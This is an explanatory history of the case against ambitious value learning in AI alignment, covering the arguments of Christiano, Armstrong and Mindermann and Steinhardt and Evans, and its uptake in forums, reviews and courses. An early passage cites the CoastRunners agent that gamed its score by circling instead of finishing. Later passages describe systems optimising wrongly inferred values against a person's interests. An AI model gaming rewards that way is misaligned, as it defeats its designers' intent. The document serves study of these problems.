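# How the case against ambitious value learning became standard reading in AI alignment

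## Value learning and the case against its ambitious form

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that act as people want them to. The system infers what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, choices or statements, rather than having a designer specify its goal. Researchers pursue this approach because hand-written goals go wrong in ways their designers do not foresee. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of an AI agent in the racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Nobody has managed to write down everything people care about, but people's actions reflect what they care about, and a machine can observe those actions.

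In late 2018 Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting essays on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research. The essays argue that value learning runs into deep trouble in its most ambitious form. Forum libraries, courses, literature reviews and books took them up in the following years. The case has three main arguments, from Paul Christiano, from Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, and from Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans. Each argument is short but has conditions that one-line summaries tend to omit.

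### What the terms mean

A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for those its owner prefers. A reward function assigns numbers step by step, and the agent tries to maximize their total. Shah (2018) points out in *What is ambitious value learning?* that the difference hardly matters here, because either will do as long as it can depend on history.

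Shah defines ambitious value learning as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function for an AI system to maximise. The function has to capture what humans care about well enough that a system more capable than any person could pursue it and make the world better than people could alone. Narrow value learning means learning what a person wants in a limited domain, such as how she likes her calendar arranged, or learning her instrumental goals (the things she wants as a means to something else), without a complete account of her values. An older usage of "value learning" covers both. The reference page *value learning* on LessWrong, a discussion forum close to the Alignment Forum, quotes a proposal in which an agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions, gives each a probability, and acts on the expected value across the pool.

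The main technical tool is inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. IRL runs the other way, from observed behaviour to the reward function that the agent appears to be pursuing. Steinhardt and Evans set it out with a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of reaching one state from another after a given action. The observer sees a record of states and actions, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on, and updates a prior over reward functions by Bayes' rule:

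P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × π_R(a₀ | s₀) × π_R(a₁ | s₁) × …

Here π_R is the policy that an agent with reward R would follow. Someone has to specify it, because the data show only the person's actions and not how wants turn into actions. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, in which the person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Better options are therefore more likely, and mistakes are random.

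Two related ideas, assistance games and reward modelling, recur in the later literature. An assistance game, also called cooperative IRL, models a human and a machine acting together for the same reward, which only the human knows. Reward modelling means training a model of human judgements of behaviour and then training an AI system to score well by that model. Under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it became a standard way to train language models. The ideas have some shared origins. Anca Dragan, whose Berkeley laboratory worked on several of these methods, recalls in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that one of her students studied cooperative IRL while another was doing what she would now call RLHF, before the method reached language models. All of these methods need some assumption about how people's actions or words relate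 to what they want.

### Why unlimited data leaves the problem open

*The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the oldest of the three arguments, is meant to show that learning human values would be difficult even with complete evidence of human behavior. In it, Christiano (2015) supposes that a machine has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy version because no real system will ever have this much data or computing power, and he considers even this version wide open.

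This is because the table only lists what the person would do. A machine that has the table can predict and imitate her perfectly, but it would also imitate her mistakes. To do better than she does, it has to depart from the table, so it needs a way to tell which entries are mistakes. Predictive accuracy, the usual standard in machine learning, doesn't help, because a model that correctly predicts all her decisions, good and bad, gets a perfect score. So IRL's account of human error, though it looks like a technical detail, determines everything the machine does differently from the human.

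Christiano found the available models of human error very simplistic. They ranged from random noise in the observations to random choice that favours better actions, whereas real decisions result from a complicated mix of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He doubted that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than fully modelling human behaviour. He also doubted that the question of what someone is optimising always has an answer. For the human brain, a principled answer would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what researchers hoped to learn.

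Christiano thought IRL worked well enough in domains where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another. He worried about tasks like designing a city or running a company, and only if the machine is supposed to outperform human experts, since matching them doesn't require an error model.

### Many values fit the same behaviour

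A natural reply is that a machine without a model of human error could learn one from the same data, together with the values. Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Mindermann, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, addressed this reply in the paper they posted in December 2017 and presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference a year later.

Their central concept is the planner, the rule that turns a person's values into actions, including any biases in that process. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The machine has to infer R from π without knowing p.

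For example, a person might pick cake over fruit 80% of the time. If g is the reward of cake minus the reward of fruit, a noisily rational chooser picks cake with probability e^g / (1 + e^g), which is 80% when g is ln 4, or about 1.39. A chooser who noisily minimises reward picks cake with probability e^(−g) / (1 + e^(−g)), which is 80% when g is −ln 4. Or the person may not care either way and pick cake out of habit.

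| Assumed planner | Reward of cake minus fruit | Predicted share of cake | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily maximises reward | +1.39 | 80% | Cake |
| Noisily minimises reward | −1.39 | 80% | Fruit |
| Ignores reward, has an 80% habit | 0 | 80% | Either |

Watching more meals will not separate these three hypotheses, because they all give exactly the same probability to every possible record of meals. The likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, so the odds among the hypotheses are the same after a thousand dinners as they were before the first. Nobody takes the reward-minimiser seriously, but only because of beliefs about people that we held before observing any meals. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

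Their paper establishes some things by proof and defends others by informal argument, and the two deserve separate treatment. The simplest theorem states that for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes a line: let the planner ignore its input and always return the policy. From work by Tom Everitt and colleagues they add a bound on the damage. Define regret as the shortfall between what the best policy would earn and what the chosen policy earns. Then whatever policy the machine adopts, some reward function exists for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. (Their introduction speaks of "near-maximal" regret; the inequality itself gives half.)

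None of this should surprise anyone who knows the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which show that no method can learn without assumptions. The standard remedy is Occam's razor, a general preference for simple hypotheses, and the paper's real contribution concerns that remedy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then exhibit three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

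- a planner that always returns the observed policy, joined to a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes whatever action pays most at once, joined to a reward of 1 for doing just what the person does and 0 for anything else;
- the same greedy pair with both signs reversed, so that an agent who seeks the worst outcome has the opposite reward.

The proof that simplicity fails to exclude the absurd pairs starts from the simplest compatible pair. A short program recovers the policy from that pair by applying the planner to the reward, and another short program builds each absurd pair from the policy. So no absurd pair can be longer than the simplest pair by more than a small constant, c. The same reasoning covers a case that is more worrying in practice. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the correct pair leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens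 the description, but the machine then has the exact opposite of the person's values.

These results hold provided that the programming language used to measure length can express the few basic operations involved as short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the claim is false in a language rigged so that the single character 0 stands for the correct pair and everything else is enormously long. To exclude such languages, they call a language "c-reasonable" if the programs for these operations have length at most c. They note that there is no settled account of what makes a language reasonable in general.

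They conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and they describe their supporting arguments as mostly qualitative. One argument starts from anchoring, the bias by which irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for goods. In a well-known experiment, those numbers were the last digits of people's social security numbers. A correct account of a person would need to specify how strong the effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary. American and Indian subjects explain the same behaviour differently, people within one culture disagree about the rational answer to standard puzzles of choice, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If so, any particular judgement about what was a bias contains information that is not in the behaviour. Finally,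 they cite, only as an indication, the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

The proved results show only a tie, in which simplicity does not favour the right values over their negation, or over no values at all, by more than a small constant. If the conjecture is also true, the problem is worse. A simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit of length, so a correct pair a hundred bits longer than an absurd one would start at odds of roughly one in 10³⁰, and a machine would settle firmly on the absurd one. The claim that "simplicity favours the wrong answer" therefore depends on the conjecture as well as the theorems.

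Another limit is that Kolmogorov complexity is an idealisation, while practical machine learning uses regularisation, a family of techniques that penalise complicated models. Shah warned in a note above *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's forum version of the result, that the proof does not clearly carry over to arbitrary regularisation, though he thought it suggestive. The theorems also concern only behaviour. In an appendix to the paper, Alice holds a strong hand at poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he holds the better cards. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell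 which reward she had, but they would need to know what the parts of the procedure stand for, which is a separate hard problem in a human brain.

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair" about value learning. Assuming that people are noisily rational is too strong, and assuming only that simpler explanations are better is too weak, but many assumptions fall between the two. People constantly judge what others want and when they fail to act on it, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. The task is to find a minimal set of such assumptions and learn the rest from data.

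The forum post has a harsher tone. It describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch could have overridden what the agent wanted, freed it to do what it had wanted all along, or changed what it wanted, and the agent's behavior fits all three readings. The main text concludes that IRL, it seems, must fail. A reader objected in the comments that plenty of natural assumptions are available. He had picked up a knife in his kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which he thought surely ruled out a great many reward functions. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that very many would remain, a lot of them simpler than the right one. Adding examples until only the right one was left, he said, would amount to writing it by hand. He also said that the post was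 old and that he didn't want to throw IRL out but to "make it work".

"Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever" no longer holds once we assume that people mostly do what is good for them. People still dispute how close a machine's values must be to the right ones, which depends on how strongly the machine will optimise for them. A household assistant could manage with values that are right about everyday matters such as knife safety. The ambitious proposal gives the inferred values to a system that will maximise them everywhere, including in situations that everyday human behaviour gives no evidence about.

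### What a wrong model of the person does

Designers who accept the need for assumptions might write a model of human error into the system. The model would be incomplete, but surely better than assuming that people never err, and designers could improve it as they found faults. The remaining argument concerns what happens while the model is still incomplete.

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains the general problem. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly, such as a person's values. If some setting of the model matches reality, fitting the model to enough data will recover that setting, given some technical conditions. If no setting does, the model is misspecified, and the fit that best predicts the data may set the latent variable to almost anything. Steinhardt's example is a straight line fitted to part of a curve. The line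 predicts well on that part, but fitting a different part would give a different slope, and more data can't reveal the "true" slope because there isn't one. This differs from overfitting, which more data does fix, because overfitting comes from having too little data for a complicated model.

The cake example can show how bad this gets. Suppose fruit is worth 1 more to the person than cake, but when the dessert trolley arrives, temptation adds 2.39 to the pull of the cake without making it any better for her. The net pull towards cake is 2.39 − 1 = 1.39, so she takes it 80% of the time, just as before. A system that assumes noisy rationality has no place for temptation in its model, so it infers from her choices that she values cake by 1.39 more than fruit, which has the wrong sign. More data only makes this wrong estimate more precise, as its standard error falls from about 0.08 after a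 thousand meals to about 0.008 after a hundred thousand.

The system then treats her occasional choices of fruit as errors and does not copy them, so it serves cake at every meal. By her real values, fruit is worth 1 and cake 0, so she averaged 0.2 per meal when left alone. A machine that imitated her would also give her 0.2. The machine that optimises the values it inferred gives her 0, while one that accounted for temptation would give her 1. The harm comes from trying to improve on her choices, which supports Christiano's point that the error model determines what "improvement" means.

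Suppose she also orders some desserts the evening before, when she can't see the trolley and isn't tempted. With a gap of 1 in favour of fruit, she will then order fruit about 73% of the time. The two records disagree, which shows that the system's model is wrong somewhere. But the records alone don't show whether she errs at the table, errs the evening before, or wants different things at different times. Most of us would trust the choices she makes the evening before, and we may well be right, but we would again be supplying an assumption.

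Steinhardt and Evans ran a similar calculation. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, finishing brings a reward that the observer must infer, and finishing late brings slightly less. She puts it off until the last possible day. After six days, a standard IRL model, which assumes she is rational apart from random noise, assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, since a rational agent would do the work on the first day or never. When she finally finishes, the model attributes the whole episode to heavy noise, and its estimate of the reward returns to about where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate discomfort and pleasure, never assigns a high probability to her not caring. The correction works here only because someone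 anticipated that particular bias and included it in the model.

The model can be wrong about more than biases. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she likes the walk. If someone keeps forgetting his password and resetting it, the system may infer that he enjoys resetting passwords. When a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, whether the blow is evidence of his values depends on mental processes that no video shows. Long plans are also a problem, because training for accuracy can favour the wrong idea of a person's goal. If a person spends 99 days on dull work for the sake of something on day 100, a system that assumes she loves dull work will predict her correctly 99% of the time. A system that is right about her goal but makes a small error about how the work leads to it could easily score lower.

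Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to this last example. The way a real person studies would show that she is studying for something, so the right model should predict the details of her behaviour better. They grant that this is reasonable but cite a precedent from language modelling, where models that treated text as a sequence of words had predicted it better than models built on grammatical trees, despite what linguistic theory would suggest. A model that is closer to the truth can therefore predict less well than a convenient but false one, at least for a while. How often this would happen with values is an empirical question that one precedent does not settle.

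Several of these worries are practical. Shah noted that the shortage of long-term data about any single person would disappear if one had her entire policy, as Christiano's thought experiment allows. Steinhardt suggested judging a model by whether it predicts well across many situations that could have arisen, not only those that did, but he conceded that it was unclear how to train a system to this standard. This standard would catch the café error, because a person who goes to cafés only when she believes them open behaves differently from one who likes the walk. It would not distinguish between the rows of the cake table, which agree in every possible situation. Misspecification and the multiplicity of compatible pairs are distinct problems, and progress on one can fail to help with the other.

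Steinhardt and Evans call IRL "a promising route to consider" and intend their list of pitfalls for the people working on it, not as an argument against it.

### Shah's series and its qualifications

Shah made a single case out of essays that their authors had not written as parts of one. His series, *Value Learning*, has eighteen essays in three parts and appeared between November 2018 and February 2019. Its stated purpose was to investigate whether one approach to alignment was feasible. For the opening part, Shah wanted to collect the best existing public writing and connect it with a narrative.

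That opening part, on ambitious value learning, has six essays. Four are reposts, by Christiano (3 November), Armstrong (5 November), Steinhardt (7 November), and Steinhardt and Evans jointly (9 November). Shah wrote the introduction, the closing essay, and a short note above each repost, and these notes supply much of the logic. The argument starts from the claim that superhuman performance requires an understanding of human bias. Perhaps a machine could learn the biases along with the values, but Armstrong replies that it can't without more assumptions. Perhaps people could then write the biases in by hand, but Steinhardt explains the risk of doing so. Read in order, the essays make a stronger case together than any of them makes alone. At the time, three of the four authors hoped to improve the methods being criticized, as their own words show, and Christiano thought the general approach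 promising.

Shah's own claim was more cautious than its effect suggests. When a reader of the opening essay observed that human behaviour is consistent with many different goals, Shah replied that he would argue against the ambitious project because it was hard and "probably not what we should be aiming for". He immediately corrected himself, saying that he would add posts by other people that argued for that claim "or weaker versions of it". He told readers in advance that the obvious formulation faced major and perhaps insurmountable conceptual obstacles, given how AI systems then worked, but that a different formulation or assumptions built into the system might overcome them.

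Shah kept to this view in discussion. A commenter proposed learning values in two stages. The machine would first find out how a person wants her life to go while she works out what she values, and would then learn her full utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah classed this as ambitious value learning with an error model that assumes people may be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most and could work, though it might still be wrong about people. The commenter thought the model was false as it stood, because he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. The part closes with an essay of 11 November entitled "Future directions for ambitious value learning", which suggests that the idea had not been abandoned.

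The middle part, "Goals vs Utility Functions", is about whether the ambitious project was necessary. The opening essay had assumed, without defence, an AI system that maximises an explicit utility function. Some in the field held that any sufficiently intelligent system must behave like such a maximiser, which would leave the utility function as the only thing people could influence, and they would have to get it right. Shah disputed this in four essays. People might build such systems, and he agreed that they would be dangerous, but he argued that mathematics does not force anyone to build them. On this view, the difficulty of ambitious value learning is a reason to look at other designs and does not prove that alignment is impossible.

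The last and longest part returns to narrow value learning. It includes a repost of another Christiano essay, on the contrast between the two forms, which the *value learning* page dates to 12 January 2019, and essays on interaction between humans and AI, machines that remain uncertain about their reward, and following human norms. Shah thought that systems which learn what people want in particular domains, including their instrumental goals, could serve as parts of AI systems that help people make better decisions and keep taking their feedback. Such a system doesn't need a final answer about human values, because people can correct it. Shah acknowledged that it still needs assumptions about what their feedback means, and he recommended asking what any alignment proposal assumes about the feedback it gets. At the end of the series, he asked readers to treat his strongest claims as impressions,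 not beliefs, and guessed that many researchers would disagree with how strongly he had put them.

Christiano's essay is mostly about the difficulty of the problem, but it ends with practical advice. He allowed that it would be reasonable to deal with the problem when it comes up, and then recommended two things to do sooner. He wrote that people who study IRL to control AI should "pay particular attention to the issue of modeling mistakes", and to what happens when a machine tries to find a better policy than the one it is learning from. He also wanted more theoretical work on the difficulty, partly because it might turn up other practical approaches that researchers could test. Shah himself worked on modelling mistakes, and Filan (2020) interviewed him about an attempt to simultaneously learn people's goals and the ways they fall short of them.

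## Forum libraries, reading groups and community votes

The series was on a list of introductory readings before its first instalment appeared. Oliver Habryka, lead developer of LessWrong, opened the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018 after a two-month public trial. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) listed helping new people enter technical alignment research as one of the site's core goals. To that end, his team had worked with researchers to create three "sequences", sets of posts meant to be read in order. He hoped they would introduce "some of the most important core ideas in AI Alignment" and become a major part of how newcomers got involved.

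The AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ listed three series. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *Embedded Agency*, on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Christiano, then at OpenAI, compiled *Iterated Amplification*, on building up human judgement step by step with AI help. Shah, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), compiled *Value Learning*. The Forum's team said the three covered "some of the major approaches to alignment" and planned to publish instalments daily for six to eight weeks.

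The first endorsement of Shah's series came from the site's editors, who had helped bring it about, before any body of readers had judged it. Established researchers were not its main audience. The AI Alignment Forum team had asked people invited to the trial how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale where 3 meant every month or two and 4 meant every week or two. The 34 who answered gave new theoretical research an average of 4.4, and summaries or explanations of existing research 3.7. The opening part of the series, with its four reposts, consisted largely of summary and explanation. Only 50 to 100 members could post directly on the Forum, but everything on it also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could read and discuss it.

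### The library and the reading list

Nearly eight years later, the AI Alignment Forum still listed the series on its page *The Library*. A copy of the page from 13 June 2026 shows 24 titles and has headings for curated sequences and community sequences. *Value Learning* is tenth of the first twelve titles, which appear to be the curated ones, since a counter at the foot of the page gives the rest as twelve of 85. The first twelve also include the other two launch sequences, Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, two collections of MIRI discussions, and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on AI systems that acquire goals of their own during training. The other title closest to Shah's subject, Joar Skalse's *The Theoretical Foundations of Reward Learning*, is among the community sequences.

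Any Forum member can promote a single post from LessWrong, but the Forum has no comparable public rule for sequences. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, published in 2021, explains that LessWrong's staff run the site and that a board drawn largely from alignment organisations oversees major decisions. The staff probably choose the curated sequences, perhaps with advice. If so, a place in the library is an editorial decision by a small group, made without stated criteria or a vote.

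In a stronger recommendation, the same FAQ directs people new to the field to "four great introductory sequences", the three from the launch and Ngo's. The Forum's own site still listed the same four under the heading *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* on 20 September 2026.

The 2026 list is evidence that the editors chose *Value Learning* as an introduction in 2018 and again in 2021, but very little evidence that they would choose it today. One commenter proposed adding the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and another called the section "even more outdated now", with nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Someone who seems to have been responsible for the site agreed and offered to use a replacement paragraph if anybody sent one, but apparently nobody did.

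### Reading groups and the word "traditional"

Shah posted the conclusion to the series on 3 February 2019. Ten days later, a group outside the Forum called Engineering Safe AI met at Cambridge University's engineering department to discuss the introduction and the part on ambitious value learning. Participants were expected to read the essays beforehand, but the organisers set aside the first half hour for anyone who hadn't finished.

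Adrià Garriga Alonso led the session. In his notice for it, *Ambitious Value Learning*, Garriga Alonso (2019) called ambitious value learning the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety (the quotation marks are his). He described the agenda as trying to learn "(or write down)" all human values so that an AI could maximise them. He added that this is "almost the only way to solve the problem" for anyone who thinks of an AI as pursuing long-term goals. According to Garriga Alonso, Shah was challenging that framing and arguing that safe AI might require stepping outside it.

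The agenda can fairly be called "traditional" if the word means that many people in the field thought of a powerful AI as a maximiser that must be given the correct utility function. That assumption was older than the series. In *What is ambitious value learning?* Shah noted that people often justified thinking of an AI as maximising an explicit utility function by appealing to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that choices between gambles satisfying certain consistency conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. They also appealed to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Christiano had been arguing against the idea of inferring the right function since 2015.

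It is much weaker as a description of what researchers were working on. The Forum's team had just presented three approaches from three organisations, and only one was value learning. Garriga Alonso's parenthesis also widens the category to include writing values down, which Shah thought unlikely to work and left out of his definition. Counting both as one agenda makes it look larger and older than that definition allows.

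Ambitious value learning, as Shah set it up, was also not a programme that anybody could carry out. He treated it as a possible way to define the behaviour we would want, which is one part of the safety problem, so he allowed "hopelessly impractical schemes". The learner could have unlimited computing power and any data, including what a person would do in an elaborate simulation with false memories of her life so far. He also named two other attempts at this definition. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of copies of herself, who have the same help. Indirect normativity specifies a procedure for working out what is valuable, rather than specifying the values directly. Given these alternatives, "almost the only way" was too strong even for someone who accepted the framing.

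The notice already simplifies the history somewhat, reducing it to a single old agenda and a series that challenged it. But Garriga Alonso kept one of Shah's main qualifications, that the need for a full set of values depends on the AI having long-term goals.

CHAI's *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019), a notice of 15 May, reports that Shah had recently led a question-and-answer session with the AI Safety Reading Group on value learning and his own work. Two groups in four months is real uptake for a set of forum essays, though neither notice gives attendance or indicates what the participants concluded.

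### The vote on the posts of 2018

A year later, LessWrong held its first annual review, asking users which posts from 2018 had held up. Seventy-five posts received the two nominations needed to go forward. After a month of written reviews, users with at least 1,000 karma, the points members earn from one another's votes, could vote until 19 January 2020.

The organisers explained the method in *Voting phase of 2018 LW review*. Each voter had 500 points to use on votes for or against posts. The first vote on a post took one point, the second two, the third three, and so on, so ten votes for one post took 55 points. This let people express strong opinions but left them fewer points for other posts.

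The only essay from Shah's series that did well was "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior", which comes from the middle part and is not about inferring values. It placed thirteenth overall and fifth among the 20 posts about AI in the results Pace announced in *2018 Review*. The opening essay of *Embedded Agency* came first, and a FAQ on Christiano's research agenda also made the top ten for AI. None of the six essays on ambitious value learning made that top ten or the overall top fifteen.

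These ranks are based on few votes. Of 430 eligible users, 59 voted, and the median post received votes from 17 people. The *2018 Review* results came with a warning that a few moderate votes could move a post by about ten places. The essays' points show the same gap in attention between the two parts of the series. The essay on goal-directedness has 139 points and 69 comments on GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, while Shah's closing essay on ambitious value learning had 48 points in a copy from March 2025.

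Shah's successful essay relies on a fact close to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. But Shah used it to challenge an argument about AI systems. If every possible agent counts as a utility maximiser, then proving that a clever agent must be one does not show whether it will pursue goals in the worrying sense. A reader can accept this and still think ambitious value learning is feasible, or reject it and think the project is hopeless, so votes for the essay do not measure support for the case against value inference.

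The vote results do not show settled agreement on goal-directedness either. One LessWrong review, apparently Shah's own, endorses the essay's argument a year later but adds, "I do not think the community actually believes it yet". Grace (2021) argued against that argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, more than a year after the vote.

The organisers then printed 41 of the top-voted essays in *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, a set of five pocket-sized volumes that Pace (2020) announced in *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order*. Shah's essay on goal-directedness closes the volume on alignment and is the only piece from his series in the online version, LessWrong's *Alignment*. The set contains nothing from the part of the series on ambitious value learning. It includes several pieces by Christiano, on the pace of AI progress and other topics,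 but not his essay on goal inference.

The selection rules may partly explain why LessWrong's best-of books for 2018 don't include the case against ambitious value learning. Pace took only essays first published in 2018, and both Christiano's essay and Armstrong and Mindermann's result were older. The review also assessed posts one at a time, which one reviewer of a different sequence regretted. That suits an essay with a complete argument better than a series in which each piece answers an objection to the last. But Shah's introduction and his essay on future directions are also missing, though both were new in 2018.

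### Later links and a newer introduction

Links from later posts are a rough measure of whether people kept using an essay. The March 2025 copy of *What is ambitious value learning?* on GreaterWrong lists 53 different posts and comments that link to it, from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Six are other essays in the series, and nine are issues of the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest that Shah edited, which leaves 38 other posts and comments.

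| Year | All links | Without the series and the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 | 1 |
| 2019 | 16 | 6 |
| 2020 | 11 | 9 |
| 2021 | 5 | 5 |
| 2022 | 7 | 7 |
| 2023 | 5 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5 |

Across all 53 links, interest appears to have surged in 2019 and soon faded. Among the remaining 38, it seems steadier, with five to nine links a year from 2019 to 2024. Even these slightly overstate interest in the essay, since they include Shah's own review of the field in 2018–19 and a 2020 article that its author posted on two forums. Twelve of the 53 links are comments.

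The titles suggest quite different uses. One is from an introduction to the safety of brain-like AI (2022), another from a training curriculum (2024), and a third from a 2024 essay arguing that instruction-following AI is easier and more likely than AI aligned with human values. A writer may link to Shah's essay for its definition, to agree with its argument, or to dispute it, and the count doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Five links a year shows that the term stayed in use among people who write on these forums. Judging whether the essay was unusually influential would require the same count for comparable essays.

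More recent introductions don't always start where Shah did. *Overview and Foundations*, the opening post of a series called "Intro to AI Alignment" that appears to date from 2026, outlines a plan to begin with why an AI would want anything. It argues that to solve new problems, a mind has to search for plans, predict their outcomes, and judge whether those outcomes achieve what it wants. The planned first post analyses this loop through model-based reinforcement learning, in which one component predicts outcomes and another evaluates them. The author expects any very capable system to have a similar structure, though not necessarily this exact design.

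This introduction focuses on the values an AI system ends up with, whereas Shah began with the values a machine might infer from people. Its opening also leans towards a view that the middle part of Shah's *Value Learning* disputed, that great capability brings goal-directedness. The introduction therefore starts from a different question and does not repeat Shah's answer to the question about inference. This is a single example, and the Forum's own list still recommended *Value Learning* in the same year.

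That list guided at least one reader. The commenter who proposed adding a course had become interested in alignment in late 2021, found the FAQ before any other clear advice, and took it "quite seriously/literally". For a while they knew of nothing important to read beyond the four sequences. They started with *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top, and found it a confusing introduction. *Value Learning* was third, and they didn't mention whether they got to it.

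## Introductory course syllabuses from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Effective Altruism Cambridge started an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, which gave newcomers a way into the field besides the Forum's reading list. The group was a local branch of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a wide range of tasks about as well as people can. Dewi Erwan ran the course, and Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, designed the curriculum. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that grew out of the Cambridge group, later took over the course.

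One cohort in 2021 had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. For the round that began in January 2022, the organisers offered each facilitator $1,000 for two to three hours' work a week over eight weeks. In the late 2022 edition, Ngo asked participants to spend about two hours a week on the core readings and one exercise, then 90 minutes discussing them in a group of four to six. Further readings were optional, so a text listed there might reach very few people, while a core text reached nearly everyone who did the work.

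Ngo mostly used texts that already existed. In November 2021, the organiser of RAISE, an earlier attempt at an AI safety course, concluded that this was why the Cambridge course was succeeding where RAISE had failed, since RAISE had tried to write its own material. Ngo replied that he hadn't had time to write much. Forum essays suited his approach, because a course built from existing texts needs free ones that make one point in ten or twenty minutes. The course could also include a single essay without the rest of its series.

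Ngo revised the readings between rounds, and other groups copied and changed them. The best evidence for the first edition is a *Technical AI Safety Reading List* adapted from the Cambridge syllabus. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023) records the readings for the round that followed Ngo's late 2022 edition, and BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) sets out the sessions a year after that. Two later syllabuses come from other groups, the *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) and *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) by MAIA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

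| Edition | Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) | Text against inferring values | Commentary on learning from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 (reconstructed) | Summary of assistance games required; cooperative IRL paper optional | Armstrong and Mindermann's paper optional | The techniques are building blocks for aligning what systems are trained to do |
| January–March 2022 | Core, with separate readings for those who knew it and those who did not | None identified in the core | Each technique has weaknesses that stop it solving the whole problem |
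| Late 2022 | Not core; cooperative IRL paper is further reading | Christiano's essay core; Armstrong's further reading | On tasks people cannot judge, IRL relies on "implausibly accurate models" of them |
| Early 2023 | Short video, apparently core | Christiano's essay, apparently core | Both placed under reward misspecification |
| March 2024 | No session | No session | Human feedback first, then scalable oversight |
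| Spring 2025 | Absent | Absent, even from further reading | Evaluators' approval is an imperfect proxy |
| Summer 2026, MIT | Not among the listed topics | Not among the listed topics | Human feedback helps but leaves gaps |

The rows for March 2024 and summer 2026 are based on session titles and summaries, which would not show a single essay assigned in a session on another topic. The row for spring 2025 is based on a full list of readings.

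### The first edition, early 2021

The *Technical AI Safety Reading List* credits only the Cambridge group, but whoever adapted the syllabus may also have changed it. The list spreads accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe over two weeks, while Ngo's later editions covered them in one. It links to a podcast episode of 17 February 2021, so it dates from that day or later.

The adapted list matches the first round in requiring "Will humans build goal-directed agents?" in week 2. In late 2021 a participant from that round noticed that Ngo had moved the essay to the week's optional readings. Shah wrote it for the middle part of his 2018 series. His better-known essay on coherence arguments was optional in the same week. The first participants' required reading from the series was therefore about the goals of AI systems, not about inferring human values.

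Value inference came up in the week called "Learning from humans". Participants had to watch parts of a lecture on imitation learning, in which a system copies what people do, and to read an introduction to reward modelling and Alex Flint's summary of assistance games. The longer optional list included Christiano's "Ambitious vs narrow value learning", Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, the original paper on cooperative IRL, a paper on the benefits of assistance over reward learning, and a summary of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. "The easy goal inference problem is still hard" was not on the list.

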